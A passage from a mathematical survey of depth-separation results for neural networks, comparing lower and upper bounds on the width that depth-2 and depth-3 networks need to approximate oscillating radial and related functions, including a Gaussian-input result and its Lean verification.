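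A depth-3 network computes a continuous function, so it cannot exactly match the jumps at the edges of the shells. Replacing each jump with a steep slope gives a function with Lipschitz constant at most $\gamma d^2$. Its mean squared difference from the original is at most $3/(\alpha^2\sqrt d)$, which shrinks as $d$ grows. The depth-3 construction then gives a network of width proportional to $d^{19/4}$, and no depth-2 network of width up to $ce^{cd}$ approximates the function this network computes with a mean squared error below $c$.

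The constant $c$ must be small because the target is zero for most inputs. Only a fraction of about $0.1/\alpha$ of inputs fall between the inner and outer radius, so a network that always outputs zero has a mean squared error of at most about $0.1/\alpha$. The theorem also holds only when $d$ exceeds some unspecified constant, so it gives no definite width for $d = 100$.

The input distribution is the larger drawback. Its density involves an oscillating Bessel function, so it is zero on infinitely many spheres. Its tail is so heavy that the average distance from the origin is infinite. In 100 dimensions, the median distance is about 4.5, but about 2% of inputs lie beyond distance 100 and 0.2% beyond distance 1,000.

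The proof depends on the distribution's tail. The tubes have sharp edges only because the transform of $\varphi$ is exactly zero outside a ball, and no distribution confined to a bounded region has that property. Under a Gaussian, each neuron's transform would extend everywhere. It would be extremely small far from the axis, but output weights of unlimited size could amplify it.

### Daniely's proof on two spheres

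Daniely (2017), in *Depth Separation for Neural Networks*, used a natural, bounded distribution and accepted a limit on the weights. The input consists of two vectors $x$ and $x'$, each uniformly distributed on the unit sphere in $d$ dimensions, so there are $2d$ inputs in all. The target is

$$F(x,x')=\sin\big(\pi d^3\langle x,x'\rangle\big).$$

This is a radial function in disguise, because $\|x+x'\|^2=2+2\langle x,x'\rangle$, so $F$ depends only on the length of $x+x'$.

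The proof replaces waves with spherical harmonics, which on a sphere take over the role that Hermite polynomials have under the Gaussian measure. The harmonics of degree $n$ are the polynomials of degree $n$, restricted to the sphere, that are orthogonal to all polynomials of lower degree. They form a space of dimension

$$N_{d,n}=\frac{(2n+d-2)\,(n+d-3)!}{n!\,(d-2)!}.$$

Let $Y_1,\dots,Y_N$ be an orthonormal basis of this space, with $N=N_{d,n}$. Among the functions of $\langle x,x'\rangle$, there is exactly one of degree $n$ up to scaling, and after scaling to length 1 it is

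$$h_n(x,x')=\frac1{\sqrt N}\sum_{i=1}^N Y_i(x)\,Y_i(x').$$

A neuron depends on its input only through $\langle v,x\rangle$ and $\langle v',x'\rangle$ for two fixed directions $v$ and $v'$. The part of it that can correlate with $h_n$ is a multiple of a single product $p(x)\,q(x')$, where $p$ and $q$ are harmonics of degree $n$ and norm 1. Since $h_n$ is a sum of $N$ such products with equal weights, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds its correlation with $p(x)\,q(x')$ by $1/\sqrt N$.

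Write the target as $g(\langle x,x'\rangle)$, and let $A$ be the $L_2$ distance from $g$ to the nearest polynomial of degree below $n$. Let $S$ be the sum of the $L_2$ norms of all the neurons, output weights included. Daniely proves that the mean squared error is at least

$$A\Big(A-\frac{2S}{\sqrt{N_{d,n}}}\Big).$$

A small error therefore requires $S$ to be at least of order $A\sqrt{N_{d,n}}$. If the weights are bounded, each neuron contributes a limited amount to $S$, so the network needs many neurons.

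To show that $A$ is not small, Daniely counts sign changes. For random $x$ and $x'$, the inner product has mean 0 and standard deviation $1/\sqrt d$. Within one standard deviation of zero, the sine has $2d^{5/2}$ half-waves, or 200,000 when $d=100$. A polynomial of degree below $d^2=10{,}000$ changes sign fewer than 10,000 times, so it has the opposite sign from the sine on almost half of these half-waves. This gives $A^2\ge1/(5e\pi)\approx0.023$ for large $d$.

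With $n=d^2$, every depth-2 ReLU network with weights up to $2^d$ and a mean squared error below $1/(50e^2\pi^2)\approx0.00027$ has width at least $2^{\Omega(d\log d)}$, where $\Omega(d\log d)$ means at least a constant times $d\log d$. A network that always outputs zero has an error of about 0.5. The estimate of $A^2$ also supports a looser error threshold of about 0.01.

For $d=100$, Daniely's formula gives a width of at least $3\times10^{55}$ at depth 2. At depth 3, the general bound shows that uniform error $\varepsilon$ needs a width of at most $16\pi d^5/\varepsilon$, or $5\times10^{12}$ at $\varepsilon=0.1$. That bound treats $x^2$ as an arbitrary Lipschitz function. Piecewise-linear interpolation of both the squares and the sine needs only about 11 million neurons in the first hidden layer and 10 million in the second.

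### The two proofs compared

Daniely's proof is a few pages of standard harmonic analysis. It applies to every function of $\langle x,x'\rangle$ that is far from all low-degree polynomials, and its bound grows faster than any fixed exponential in $d$. The construction has no infinite tail and no unidentified signs. But the proof needs the limit on weights, because a neuron's overlap with the target is tiny but not zero, so a neuron with a huge output weight can contribute as much as many ordinary ones. At $d=100$, the lower bound shrinks to a single neuron once weights reach about $10^{58}$. Eldan and Shamir's bound has no such threshold, because their neurons contribute nothing outside the tubes.

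A weight limit of $2^{100}\approx10^{30}$ hardly restricts any network used in practice. Whether weights are bounded matters more in theory, because one could hope that a narrow network would represent the target by using enormous weights of opposite signs that nearly cancel.

The limit can also apply to the total size of the weights instead of to each weight. In *Depth Separation in Norm-Bounded Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, Parkinson, Ongie and colleagues (2024) use the sampling argument familiar from Barron's theorem to show that a depth-2 network of any width whose squared weights have a moderate sum is close to a narrow network with weights of similar total size. If no such narrow network can approximate the target, neither can the wide one. Approximating Daniely's target at depth 2 therefore requires squared weights with an exponentially large sum, even at infinite width. They also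 replace the sine with a zigzag function that has only $3d$ cycles while $\sqrt d\,\langle x,x'\rangle$ goes from $-1$ to $1$, and the required sum is still exponential in $d$.

Bortolotto and colleagues extend Daniely's method to radial functions of Gaussian inputs, where the lower bound on width is of order $2^{d/4}$ for ridge functions of bounded size.

### Balls and ellipsoids

The signed shells are a contrived target, so several papers use simpler ones. *Depth-Width Tradeoffs in Approximating Natural Functions with Neural Networks* (Safran and Shamir, 2016) uses the function that equals 1 inside a ball and 0 outside. Checking whether two points are within a given distance of each other amounts to computing such a function.

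The lower bound for balls follows from the one for shells. Each shell is the difference of two balls, so the shell target is a signed sum of about $d^2$ pairs of ball functions. If depth-2 networks of moderate width could approximate every ball with mean squared error $\varepsilon$, adding them up would approximate the shell target with an $L_2$ error of order $d^2\sqrt\varepsilon$. That error cannot fall below a constant, so for at least one ball $\varepsilon$ must be at least a constant times $1/d^4$. Rescaling the inputs turns this ball into any other ball, and a linear map turns it into any ellipsoid, so the result holds for all of them, each under its own transformed version of the heavy-tailed distribution. *Optimization-Based Separations for Neural Networks* (2021) uses a similar decomposition, in which a radial square wave with $m$ cycles is a signed sum of $2m+2$ ball functions.

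The theorem's weakness is that it rules out small depth-2 networks only at a mean squared error of $1/d^4$. For $d = 100$ this is $10^{-8}$, and a network that misclassifies one in a million inputs could have a larger error. The theorem does not exclude a small depth-2 network that is right 99% of the time. A depth-3 network reaches mean squared error $\delta$ with width of order $d^2/\delta$, so width of order $d^6$ is enough to reach $1/d^4$.

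Safran and Shamir also trained networks to fit a ball in 100 dimensions, using 500,000 examples whose distances from the origin were spread evenly between 0 and 2. A depth-3 network with hidden layers of 100 and 20 neurons fitted the ball better than depth-2 networks with up to 800 neurons, the largest of which had about eight times as many parameters. This experiment cannot show whether the wide networks were unable to represent the ball accurately or whether training failed to find the right weights.

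Their other result concerns functions of $\|x\|_1=|x_1|+\dots+|x_d|$. A depth-3 ReLU network computes $\max(0,\|x\|_1-1)$ exactly with $2d$ neurons in its first hidden layer. A depth-2 ReLU network can bend only along the hyperplanes where one of its neurons switches on, and each hyperplane passes close to only a small part of the surface $\|x\|_1=1$, where the target bends. For some input distribution, a mean squared error of order $\epsilon^2$ therefore requires width at least about $1/\epsilon$, up to logarithmic factors, with the bound capped at a quantity exponential in $d$. At moderate accuracy this bound is only polynomial. They conjecture that the required width is much larger, since they know of no depth-2 network with fewer than about $2^d$ neurons that achieves better than constant accuracy.

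### Targets without radial symmetry

Venturi, Jelassi and colleagues (2021), in *Depth separation beyond radial functions*, extended the tube argument to a function built directly from ReLUs:

$$f(x)=\exp\Big(2\pi i\,d^2\sum_{k=1}^d\max(0,x_k)\Big).$$

The function $f$ takes complex values of absolute value 1. Where the signs of all the inputs are fixed, the sum includes the same positive inputs throughout, so $f$ is a single wave. The wave's direction depends on which inputs are positive, so the $2^d$ sign patterns produce $2^d$ different waves. One tube can contain the frequencies of only a few of them.

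The inputs are independent, each with density $\tfrac32\big(\tfrac{\sin\pi t}{\pi t}\big)^4$. The tail of this density falls like $t^{-4}$, far more slowly than a Gaussian's, and as before its square root has a Fourier transform that is exactly zero beyond a certain frequency. For every depth-2 network of width $w$, with any weights, the mean squared error is at least

$$1-1300\,w\,d^2\,(0.75)^d .$$

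Reaching an $L_2$ error of ½ therefore takes at least 180,000 neurons when $d=100$ and about $10^{17}$ when $d=200$. A network that outputs zero has an error of 1, so the bound applies even to networks that only halve this error. Its constants are also explicit, unlike those in the bound for signed shells. A depth-3 network can reach a fixed accuracy with on the order of $d^6$ neurons by computing the terms $\max(0,x_k)$ in its first hidden layer and approximating the wave in its second.

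According to Venturi and colleagues, the proof needs both a heavy-tailed distribution and a frequency that grows with $d$. If the frequency is too low, the $2^d$ waves crowd together near the origin, where the tubes overlap and cover everything. If the distribution is too concentrated, the tubes become so thick that they also overlap.

### How fast the targets oscillate

All of these constructions, except the ball functions and the functions of $\|x\|_1$, rely on targets whose slope grows as a power of the dimension.

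| Target | Largest slope | Slope at $d=100$ | Mean squared error that small depth-2 networks cannot beat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed shells (Eldan and Shamir) | order $d^2$ | over 10,000 | a small constant, not computed |
| Sine of $\langle x,x'\rangle$ (Daniely) | $\sqrt2\,\pi d^3$ | 4.4 million | 0.00027 |
| Zigzag of $\langle x,x'\rangle$ (Parkinson and colleagues) | order $d^{3/2}$ | thousands | 0.00027 |
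| Wave of $\sum\max(0,x_k)$ (Venturi and colleagues) | $2\pi d^{5/2}$ | 630,000 | 0.25 |
| Ball or ellipsoid (Safran and Shamir) | one jump | one jump | order $1/d^4$ |

Dividing a target by its largest slope gives it a largest slope of 1 and divides the error by the same number, as with Yehudai and Shamir's neuron. At $d=100$, this rescaling turns Daniely's target into a ripple with a height of about $2\times10^{-7}$, and the lower bound applies to $L_2$ errors below about $4\times10^{-9}$. The ratio $L/\varepsilon$ is then about $3\times10^8$, far above the threshold of about $\sqrt d=10$ for Lipschitz functions on the cube.

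Safran and colleagues point out that people rarely want to learn functions that oscillate this rapidly, and that gradient-based training may fail on them at any depth. They also note that when the slope or the accuracy must change with $d$, an exponential lower bound in $d$ does not show that the dimension itself causes the exponential width.

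## An exponential lower bound under the Gaussian measure

Eldan and Shamir's lower bound needs a heavy-tailed input distribution, and Daniely's applies to pairs of points on spheres. In October 2026 Bortolotto and colleagues proved an exponential lower bound for inputs drawn from the standard Gaussian measure. Their target is the radial function

$$F(x)=\sin\big(4\pi\sqrt d\,\|x\|^2\big).$$

The proof adapts Daniely's argument, replacing spherical harmonics with Hermite polynomials. A ridge function is almost orthogonal to every radial function of high Hermite degree, so a sum of ridge functions needs very many terms, or very large ones, to approximate $F$.

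### The theorem for radial functions

The general theorem covers any radial function $F$ with a finite mean square. Choose an even degree $n_0$ and let $A^2$ be the squared mass of $F$ at Hermite degrees $n_0$ and above. Let $S$ be a sum of $w$ ridge functions $g_i(\langle u_i,x\rangle)$, each with $L_2$ norm at most $M$. If the mean squared error of $S$ is at most $A^2/2$, then

$$w\;\ge\;\frac{A}{4M\sqrt{K_{n_0}}},\qquad K_n=\mathbb E\big[V_1^{\,n}\big],$$

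where $V_1$ is the first coordinate of a unit vector $V$ that points in a uniformly random direction. With 100 inputs $V_1$ is typically about 0.1 in size, so the average of a high power of it is tiny and the bound is large.

### Averaging over rotations

Averaging a function over all rotations of its input gives the radial function closest to the original in $L_2$ distance. For a ridge function $g(\langle u,x\rangle)$, randomly rotating the input amounts to replacing $u$ with a random direction $V$, so the average is $\mathbb E_V\,g(\langle V,x\rangle)$.

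For $g(t)=t^2-1$, which is the Hermite polynomial $h_2$, the ridge function is $\langle V,x\rangle^2-1$. The average of $\langle V,x\rangle^2$ over directions $V$ is $\|x\|^2/d$, so the radial part of the ridge function is $\|x\|^2/d-1$. The ridge function has squared norm $2$ and its radial part has squared norm $2/d$. The radial part therefore has a fraction $1/d$ of the squared norm, which is exactly $K_2=\mathbb E[V_1^2]$.

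The calculation is the same at every degree. Rotations do not move mass between degrees, so each degree can be treated separately. The degree-$n$ part of $g(\langle u,x\rangle)$ is a multiple of $h_n(\langle u,x\rangle)$, and Hermite polynomials in two different directions satisfy

$$\mathbb E_x\big[h_n(\langle u,x\rangle)\,h_n(\langle v,x\rangle)\big]=n!\,\langle u,v\rangle^n .$$

Because the averaging is an orthogonal projection, the squared norm of the average equals its inner product with the original function. Replacing $v$ with $V$ and averaging gives $n!\,\mathbb E\langle u,V\rangle^n=n!\,K_n$. The original function has squared norm $n!$, so the projection multiplies the squared norm at degree $n$ by $K_n$.

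For odd $n$ this factor is zero, because $V$ and $-V$ are equally likely. For even $n$,

$$K_n=\frac{1\cdot3\cdot5\cdots(n-1)}{d\,(d+2)(d+4)\cdots(d+n-2)} .$$

With 100 inputs, $K_2$ is 0.01, $K_4$ is about 0.0003 and $K_{10}$ is about $8\times10^{-8}$. At $n=d$ the product has $d/2$ factors, and the largest is the last, $(d-1)/(2d-2)=\tfrac12$, so $K_d\le2^{-d/2}$. Bortolotto and colleagues use this bound, but it is loose, since the first factor is only $1/d$. The product is exactly $2^{1-d}$, or about $1.6\times10^{-30}$ with 100 inputs.

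### From small correlations to a width bound

A radial function has the same correlation with a ridge function as with the ridge function's average over rotations, because the difference between the ridge function and its average is orthogonal to every radial function. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then bounds the correlation between the degree-$n$ parts of $F$ and of a ridge function by $\sqrt{K_n}$ times the product of their norms.

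The ratio $K_{n+2}/K_n=(n+1)/(d+n)$ never exceeds 1, so $K_n$ does not grow along the even degrees and $K_{n_0}$ serves for all degrees from $n_0$ up. Adding these degrees together, the correlation between the high-degree part of $F$ and one ridge function $g_i$ is at most $\sqrt{K_{n_0}}\,A\,\|g_i\|$. The error at low degrees can only add to the total, so dropping it and expanding the square gives

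$$\|F-S\|^2\;\ge\;A^2-2\sqrt{K_{n_0}}\,A\sum_{i=1}^w\|g_i\|\;\ge\;A^2-2\sqrt{K_{n_0}}\,A\,wM .$$

Each neuron lowers this bound by at most $2\sqrt{K_{n_0}}\,AM$, so lowering it from $A^2$ to $A^2/2$ takes at least $A/(4M\sqrt{K_{n_0}})$ neurons, which proves the theorem.

### Sign changes that a polynomial cannot follow

To apply the theorem with $n_0=d$, we must show that $F$ has at least a fixed amount of mass at degrees $d$ and above, for every large even $d$. Let $t=\|x\|^2/d$, which has mean 1 and standard deviation $\sqrt{2/d}$. The target is $\sin(4\pi d^{3/2}t)$. A radial polynomial of degree below $d$ in $x$ is a polynomial of degree below $d/2$ in $t$, so $A$ is the $L_2$ distance from the sine to the nearest polynomial in $t$ of degree below $d/2$.

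Daniely's sign-counting argument also works here. The sine has $8d$ half-waves between $t=1-1/\sqrt d$ and $t=1+1/\sqrt d$. For $d=100$ that is 800, while a polynomial of degree at most 49 can change sign at most 49 times, so the sine and the polynomial have opposite signs on about half of the half-waves. On those half-waves, the error is at least as large as the sine in absolute value. Bortolotto and colleagues prove a weaker count of at least $d$ such half-waves, and they show that the density of $t$ in this window is at least a constant times $\sqrt d$. These two bounds imply that $A$ stays above a constant $c$ that does not depend on $d$.

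Following the estimates through the proof gives $c\approx0.08$, so the lower bound as stated applies to $L_2$ errors below about 0.057. For comparison, a network that outputs zero has an error of 0.71.

The loss comes from the counting, and an exact calculation avoids it. The generating function of the Laguerre polynomials gives the Hermite expansion of $e^{i\lambda\|x\|^2}$, whose squared mass at degree $2k$ is

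$$\binom{k+d/2-1}{k}\,p^{d/2}(1-p)^k,\qquad p=\frac1{1+4\lambda^2}.$$

These numbers form a negative binomial distribution with average degree $4\lambda^2d$. The sine is the imaginary part of this function, so its mass at each degree is at most what the formula gives. For $\lambda=4\pi\sqrt d$ and $d=100$ inputs, the average degree is about 6.3 million, and less than $10^{-200}$ of the mass lies below degree 100. Hence $A^2$ is almost exactly ½, and the lower bound applies to any $L_2$ error up to 0.5, including an accuracy of 0.1.

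### The depth-3 network

As with other radial functions, a depth-3 network can approximate $\|x\|^2$ with its first hidden layer and the sine with its second. This target keeps oscillating far from the origin, where Eldan and Shamir's is zero, so the network's error must also stay moderate on the rare inputs there.

The first hidden layer approximates each $x_i^2$ by a piecewise linear function for $|x_i|\le R$ and by a constant beyond. The sine changes by up to $4\pi\sqrt d$ per unit of $\|x\|^2$, so for a final error of $\varepsilon$ the construction keeps the error in $\|x\|^2$ below $\varepsilon/(16\pi\sqrt d)$. For $d=100$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, this bound is about 0.0002, while $\|x\|^2$ is typically about 100.

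The second hidden layer replaces the sine by straight segments between $-1$ and $R^2+1$, again with constant values outside. Its output therefore stays between $-1$ and 1 for every input, and the network is never wrong by more than 2. Setting

$$R^2=2d\ln2+8\ln(4/\varepsilon)$$

makes the probability of an input beyond distance $R$ at most $\varepsilon^2/16$, so those inputs contribute at most $\varepsilon^2/4$ to the mean squared error. For 100 inputs and accuracy 0.1, $R$ is about 13. The width is at most

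$$C\,\frac{d^{5/2}\,\big(d+\log(1/\varepsilon)\big)}{\varepsilon}$$

for some constant $C$, and no weight exceeds a constant times $d+\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

### Widths for 100, 200 and 1,000 inputs

The next table uses an accuracy of 0.1 throughout. Its last column counts the neurons in the first hidden layer, the larger one, with all constants included. This count uses the true error of linear interpolation, which is far smaller than the bound in the proof. The other columns leave out the constants $C$ and $c$ and the ridge-function size $M$.

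| Inputs $d$ | Depth 2, $2^{d/4}$ | Depth 2, exact $1/\sqrt{K_d}=2^{(d-1)/2}$ | Depth 3, $d^{5/2}(d+\ln\frac1\varepsilon)/\varepsilon$ | Depth 3, neurons counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $3.4\times10^7$ | $8.0\times10^{14}$ | $1.0\times10^8$ | 1.8 million |
| 200 | $1.1\times10^{15}$ | $9.0\times10^{29}$ | $1.1\times10^9$ | 8.4 million |
| 1,000 | $1.8\times10^{75}$ | $2.3\times10^{150}$ | $3.2\times10^{11}$ | 300 million |

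At $d=100$, the factor $2^{d/4}$ is smaller than the depth-3 formula, so the two published rates do not separate the depths. They cross at $d=108$. The depth-2 rate is about a million times larger than the depth-3 rate at $d=200$, and about $10^{64}$ times larger at $d=1{,}000$. With the exact value of $K_d$, the crossing is at $d=48$.

The construction of Bortolotto and colleagues, exactly as written, needs about $1.4\times10^{11}$ neurons in the first hidden layer for 100 inputs. Their proof bounds the error of interpolating $t^2$ with $K$ segments by $4R^2/K$, but the true error is at most $R^2/(4K^2)$, which reduces the count to 1.8 million. The separation between polynomial and exponential growth holds with either bound, but the difference matters a good deal for whether that separation is visible at 100 inputs.

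### Steepness and the polynomial upper bound

Under the Gaussian measure, a depth-2 network of polynomial width suffices when the ratio $L/\varepsilon$ of Lipschitz constant to accuracy is fixed. The new theorem is compatible with this because its target gets steeper as $d$ grows. The target's slope reaches $8\pi d$ at typical inputs, so $L/\varepsilon$ is about 25,000 when $d = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The low-degree argument would then keep Hermite polynomials up to degree $(L/\varepsilon)^2$, about 630 million, which gives no useful bound on the width. Hsu and colleagues sketch an alternative bound, $(dL/\varepsilon)^{O(d)}$, which is smaller here but still exponential in $d$.

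The lower bound also holds for $\sin(\|x\|^2)$, which is much less steep than $F$. With $d=100$ inputs, its slope at typical inputs is only $2\sqrt d=20$. This function is the case $\lambda=1$ in the mass formula, and its average Hermite degree is $4d$. Less than $10^{-10}$ of its mass lies below degree 100 when $d=100$, so the theorem gives the same bound as for $F$ with $n_0=d$, at least $1.4\times10^{14}/M$ neurons for an $L_2$ error of up to 0.5.

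At a fixed accuracy, the slope of a hard function must grow at least about as fast as $\sqrt{d/\log d}$. The typical slope of $\sin(\|x\|^2)$ grows like $\sqrt d$, which is within a factor of about $\sqrt{\log d}$ of the smallest possible. The factor $d$ in the published target simplifies the sign-counting proof but is not needed for hardness.

### The limit on weights

The theorem limits the size $M$ of each ridge function. For a ReLU neuron with output weight $v$, inner weights $a$ and bias $b$, the $L_2$ norm is at most $|v|\sqrt{\|a\|^2+b^2}$. If no weight or bias exceeds $B$ in absolute value, then $M\le B^2\sqrt{d+1}$. The width bound therefore remains exponential if $B$ grows more slowly than any exponential in $d$.

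At moderate dimensions, allowing for the size of the weights weakens the bound considerably. In the depth-3 network for 100 inputs, the largest weight or bias is about 170. Allowing a depth-2 network parameters of the same size gives $M\approx290{,}000$. The bound with $2^{d/4}$ and $c=0.08$ then requires only three neurons. With the exact values of $K_d$ and $A$, it requires about 480 million, compared with 1.8 million at depth 3.

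Raising the cutoff $n_0$, which the general theorem leaves free, improves the bound further. Nearly all the mass of $F$ lies above half its average degree, so for 100 inputs $n_0$ can be about 3.2 million instead of 100. The bound then exceeds $10^{120}/M$ and grows like $2^{\Omega(d\log d)}$, the rate Daniely obtained on spheres. A network would need weights of around $10^{60}$ to avoid this bound.

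As in Daniely's proof, the limit comes from adding up the norms of the neurons, and this sum can be very large even when the neurons nearly cancel.

In a note from 2019, de la Salle (2019), in *Harmonic Analysis on the Sphere and Depth Separation for Neural Networks*, removed the limit from Daniely's theorem by counting ranks instead of adding up norms. A function of two points $x$ and $x'$ works like a matrix, with a row for each $x$ and a column for each $x'$. Restricted to spherical harmonics of degree $n$, a single neuron becomes a matrix of rank at most 1, because it depends on $x$ only through its inner product with one direction. A network of width $w$ therefore has rank at most $w$ at each degree, however large its weights are. The target is a multiple of the identity matrix on a space of dimension $N_{d,n}$. A matrix of rank $w$ misses at least $N_{d,n}-w$ of the identity's $N_{d,n}$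 equal directions, so the mean squared error is at least

$$A^2\Big(1-\frac{w}{N_{d,n}}\Big),$$

where $A^2$ is now the target's squared mass at degrees $n$ and above.

De la Salle does not discuss Gaussian inputs, but the argument carries over to them. If $y$ and $z$ are independent standard Gaussian vectors, then $x=(y+z)/\sqrt2$ is also standard Gaussian, and

$$\|x\|^2=\tfrac12\big(\|y\|^2+\|z\|^2\big)+\langle y,z\rangle .$$

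For fixed lengths of $y$ and $z$, their directions are independent and uniform on the sphere. A radial function of $x$ then depends only on the inner product of the two directions, and each neuron depends on $\langle u,y\rangle$ and $\langle u,z\rangle$ for one direction $u$. This is Daniely's setting, so the rank bound applies to every pair of lengths and hence on average. With 100 inputs, the target $F$ has almost none of its mass below spherical-harmonic degree 100 for typical lengths, and $N_{100,100}$ is about $3.4\times10^{58}$. An $L_2$ error below 0.5 therefore requires more than $10^{58}$ neurons, whatever their weights. The weight limit in the theorem of Bortolotto and colleagues comes from the method of proof, not from the Gaussian measure.

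Researchers have largely overlooked this note, which de la Salle marked as not for publication. In *Every Layer Counts*, Safran (2026) presents a new construction as the answer to whether an exponential separation can combine a bounded input region with unrestricted weights. That construction places the inputs exponentially far from the origin. De la Salle's bound and Daniely's depth-3 network together already give an exponential separation with unrestricted weights on two unit spheres.

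### What the Lean verification covers

Bortolotto and colleagues formalised all their theorems, lemmas, propositions and corollaries in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The language models Claude Fable and GPT Sol helped with the formalisation, and the authors themselves audited the Lean statements of the theorems, lemmas and corollaries. The audit is still needed because, as the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* explains, Lean can check that a statement has a proof but not that it is the statement its authors meant. The project also checks automatically that the proofs use only Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out gaps filled by an added assumption.

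In the verified separation, the lower bound holds for every even $d$ above a fixed threshold and for arbitrary ridge functions with norm at most $M$. The upper bound holds for every $d\ge1$ and every accuracy up to 1, and it includes the limit on the depth-3 network's weights. The statements establish that the constants $c$ and $C$ and the threshold exist but give no useful numerical values for them, so the computer check covers the exponential and polynomial rates. It does not cover the exact value $2^{1-d}$ for $K_d$, the mass formula, the neuron counts or the extension to unrestricted weights.

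## Whether dimension alone makes approximation hard

For every hard function described so far, the slope of the target, the spread of the inputs, or the accuracy demanded also grows with the number of inputs $d$. Dimension may therefore not be the cause of the exponential width. For example, if a theorem gives a width of $2^d$ at an error of $\varepsilon=d^{-3}$, that width can also be written as $2^{\varepsilon^{-1/3}}$, which does not contain $d$. In 2019 Safran and colleagues asked whether the widths needed at depth 2 and depth 3 can still differ by more than a power of $d$ when slope, spread and accuracy all stay fixed.

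### Rescaling a lower bound

If a target $f$ has Lipschitz constant $L$ and inputs within distance $R$ of the origin, and no depth-2 network of width $w$ approximates it with $L_2$ error below $\varepsilon$, then, as with Daniely's target, the same width bound holds for $f/L$ at the finer accuracy $\varepsilon/L$. The rescaled target has Lipschitz constant 1, and multiplying the output weights of a network that approximates it by $L$ gives a network of the same width that approximates $f$ with $L$ times the error.

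Stretching the inputs by a factor of $L$ gives the function $f(x/L)$, which also has Lipschitz constant 1. The inputs then extend to distance $RL$, and the error stays at $\varepsilon$. Multiplying the first-layer weights by $L$ turns a network for the stretched function into one for $f$. For example, approximating $\sin(100t)$ on $[-1,1]$ to within 0.5 takes exactly as many neurons as approximating $\tfrac1{100}\sin(100t)$ to within 0.005, or $\sin t$ on $[-100,100]$ to within 0.5.

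Rescaling can move a large factor between the slope $L$, the distance $R$ and the accuracy $\varepsilon$, but it cannot change $RL/\varepsilon$. Safran uses a similar ratio for networks that must match a target exactly, with the range of the target's values in place of $\varepsilon$. The next table gives each quantity up to constant factors. The last column gives the $L_2$ error that remains unattainable after rescaling to slope 1 and a typical distance of 1.

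| Target | Slope | Typical distance | $L_2$ error ruled out | Same, at slope 1 and distance 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed shells (Eldan and Shamir) | $d^2$ | $\sqrt d$ | constant | $d^{-5/2}$ |
| Sine of $\langle x,x'\rangle$ (Daniely) | $d^3$ | constant | constant | $d^{-3}$ |
| Wave of $\sum\max(0,x_k)$ (Venturi and colleagues) | $d^{5/2}$ | $\sqrt d$ | constant | $d^{-3}$ |
| Cone $\max(0,1-\|x\|)$ (Safran and colleagues) | 1 | constant | $d^{-6}$ | $d^{-6}$ |
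| $\sin(4\pi\sqrt d\,\|x\|^2)$, Gaussian (Bortolotto and colleagues) | $d$ | $\sqrt d$ | constant | $d^{-3/2}$ |
| $\sin(\|x\|^2)$, Gaussian | $\sqrt d$ | $\sqrt d$ | constant | $d^{-1}$ |

The cone does not oscillate, and its slope never exceeds 1. The lower bound for the cone follows from the lower bound for balls, because a ball function with a slightly blurred edge is the difference of two cones of different sizes, each multiplied by a large number. These multipliers magnify the approximation error, so the theorem applies only at accuracy $d^{-6}$.

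The last row can hardly be improved for Gaussian inputs, because the slope of $\sin(\|x\|^2)$ is within a factor of about $\sqrt{\log d}$ of the smallest possible.

### Radial functions with slope 1

Most of these targets are radial or easy to turn into radial ones. Safran and colleagues proved that radial functions cannot give a separation once all three quantities are fixed. For every radial function with Lipschitz constant 1, some depth-2 network of width

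$$\exp\big(O(\varepsilon^{-9}\log(d/\varepsilon))\big)$$

has uniform error at most $\varepsilon$ on the unit ball, where $O(\cdot)$ means at most a constant times the expression inside. At a fixed accuracy, this is a power of $d$. They also proved a width bound of $\exp(O(d\log(1/\varepsilon)))$, which is a power of $1/\varepsilon$ when $d$ is fixed.

The proof of the first bound begins with neurons whose activation is $e^z$. Averaging $e^{\langle v,x\rangle}$ over all unit vectors $v$ gives a function that depends only on $r=\|x\|$:

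$$F_d(r)=1+\frac{r^2}{2d}+\frac{r^4}{8d(d+2)}+\cdots$$

The average over a random sample of $36/\delta^2$ directions can be within $\delta$ of this average on the whole ball, in any dimension. ReLU neurons can approximate $e^z$ along each direction, so a depth-2 ReLU network can approximate $F_d$ with a width that does not depend on $d$.

The next step extracts single powers of $r$ from $F_d$. For a small number $\eta$,

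$$\frac{2d}{\eta^2}\big(F_d(\eta r)-1\big)=r^2+\frac{\eta^2r^4}{4(d+2)}+\cdots,$$

and everything except $r^2$ vanishes as $\eta$ shrinks. Combining $F_d$ at several scales isolates $r^{2k}$ in the same way. The large factor in front also magnifies any error in $F_d$, so the network must approximate $F_d$ very precisely, and the width for $r^{2k}$ becomes $\exp(O(k^2\log(d/\varepsilon)))$. Finally, a polynomial in $r^2$ approximates the target.

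The exponent $\varepsilon^{-9}$ is very pessimistic. The proof uses polynomials of degree about $64/\varepsilon^3$, or 64,000 for an accuracy of 0.1, whereas a classical theorem of Jackson shows that degree 14 is enough. The resulting bound on the width is polynomial in $d$ but too loose to be useful for 100 inputs.

The other bound comes from blurring the target with a narrow Gaussian, which changes its values by at most $\varepsilon/2$ and makes its Fourier transform decay quickly. The blurred function has a finite Fourier moment, though it is exponential in $d$, and a theorem of Klusowski and Barron for ReLU networks then bounds the width. Blurring requires only that the target have bounded slope, so the argument does not really depend on radial symmetry.

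No width bound can be polynomial in $d$ and $1/\varepsilon$ together, at least for weights below an exponential limit. Consider

$$f(x)=\frac{\sin(2\pi d^3\|x\|^2)}{2\pi d^3},$$

whose slope on the unit ball is at most 2. If $y$ and $z$ are unit vectors and $x=(y+z)/2$, then $f(x)$ equals Daniely's sine of $\langle y,z\rangle$ divided by $2\pi d^3$, up to sign. An approximation of $f$ with $1/\varepsilon$ around $23{,}000\,d^3$ would give an approximation of Daniely's target good enough to contradict his theorem, unless its width is at least $2^{\Omega(d\log d)}$. A width polynomial in $d$ and $1/\varepsilon$ would be polynomial in $d$ at this accuracy. The upper bound $\exp(O(d\log(1/\varepsilon)))$ becomes $\exp(O(d\log d))$ there, so it matches the lower bound up to the constant in the exponent.

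These results did not cover functions that are not radial. Hsu and colleagues showed that when the inputs are uniform on a cube, every function whose slope is bounded by a fixed constant is easy to approximate to a fixed $L_2$ error. Any separation with all three quantities fixed would therefore need a target without radial symmetry and an input distribution far from uniform.

### Inner product modulo 2

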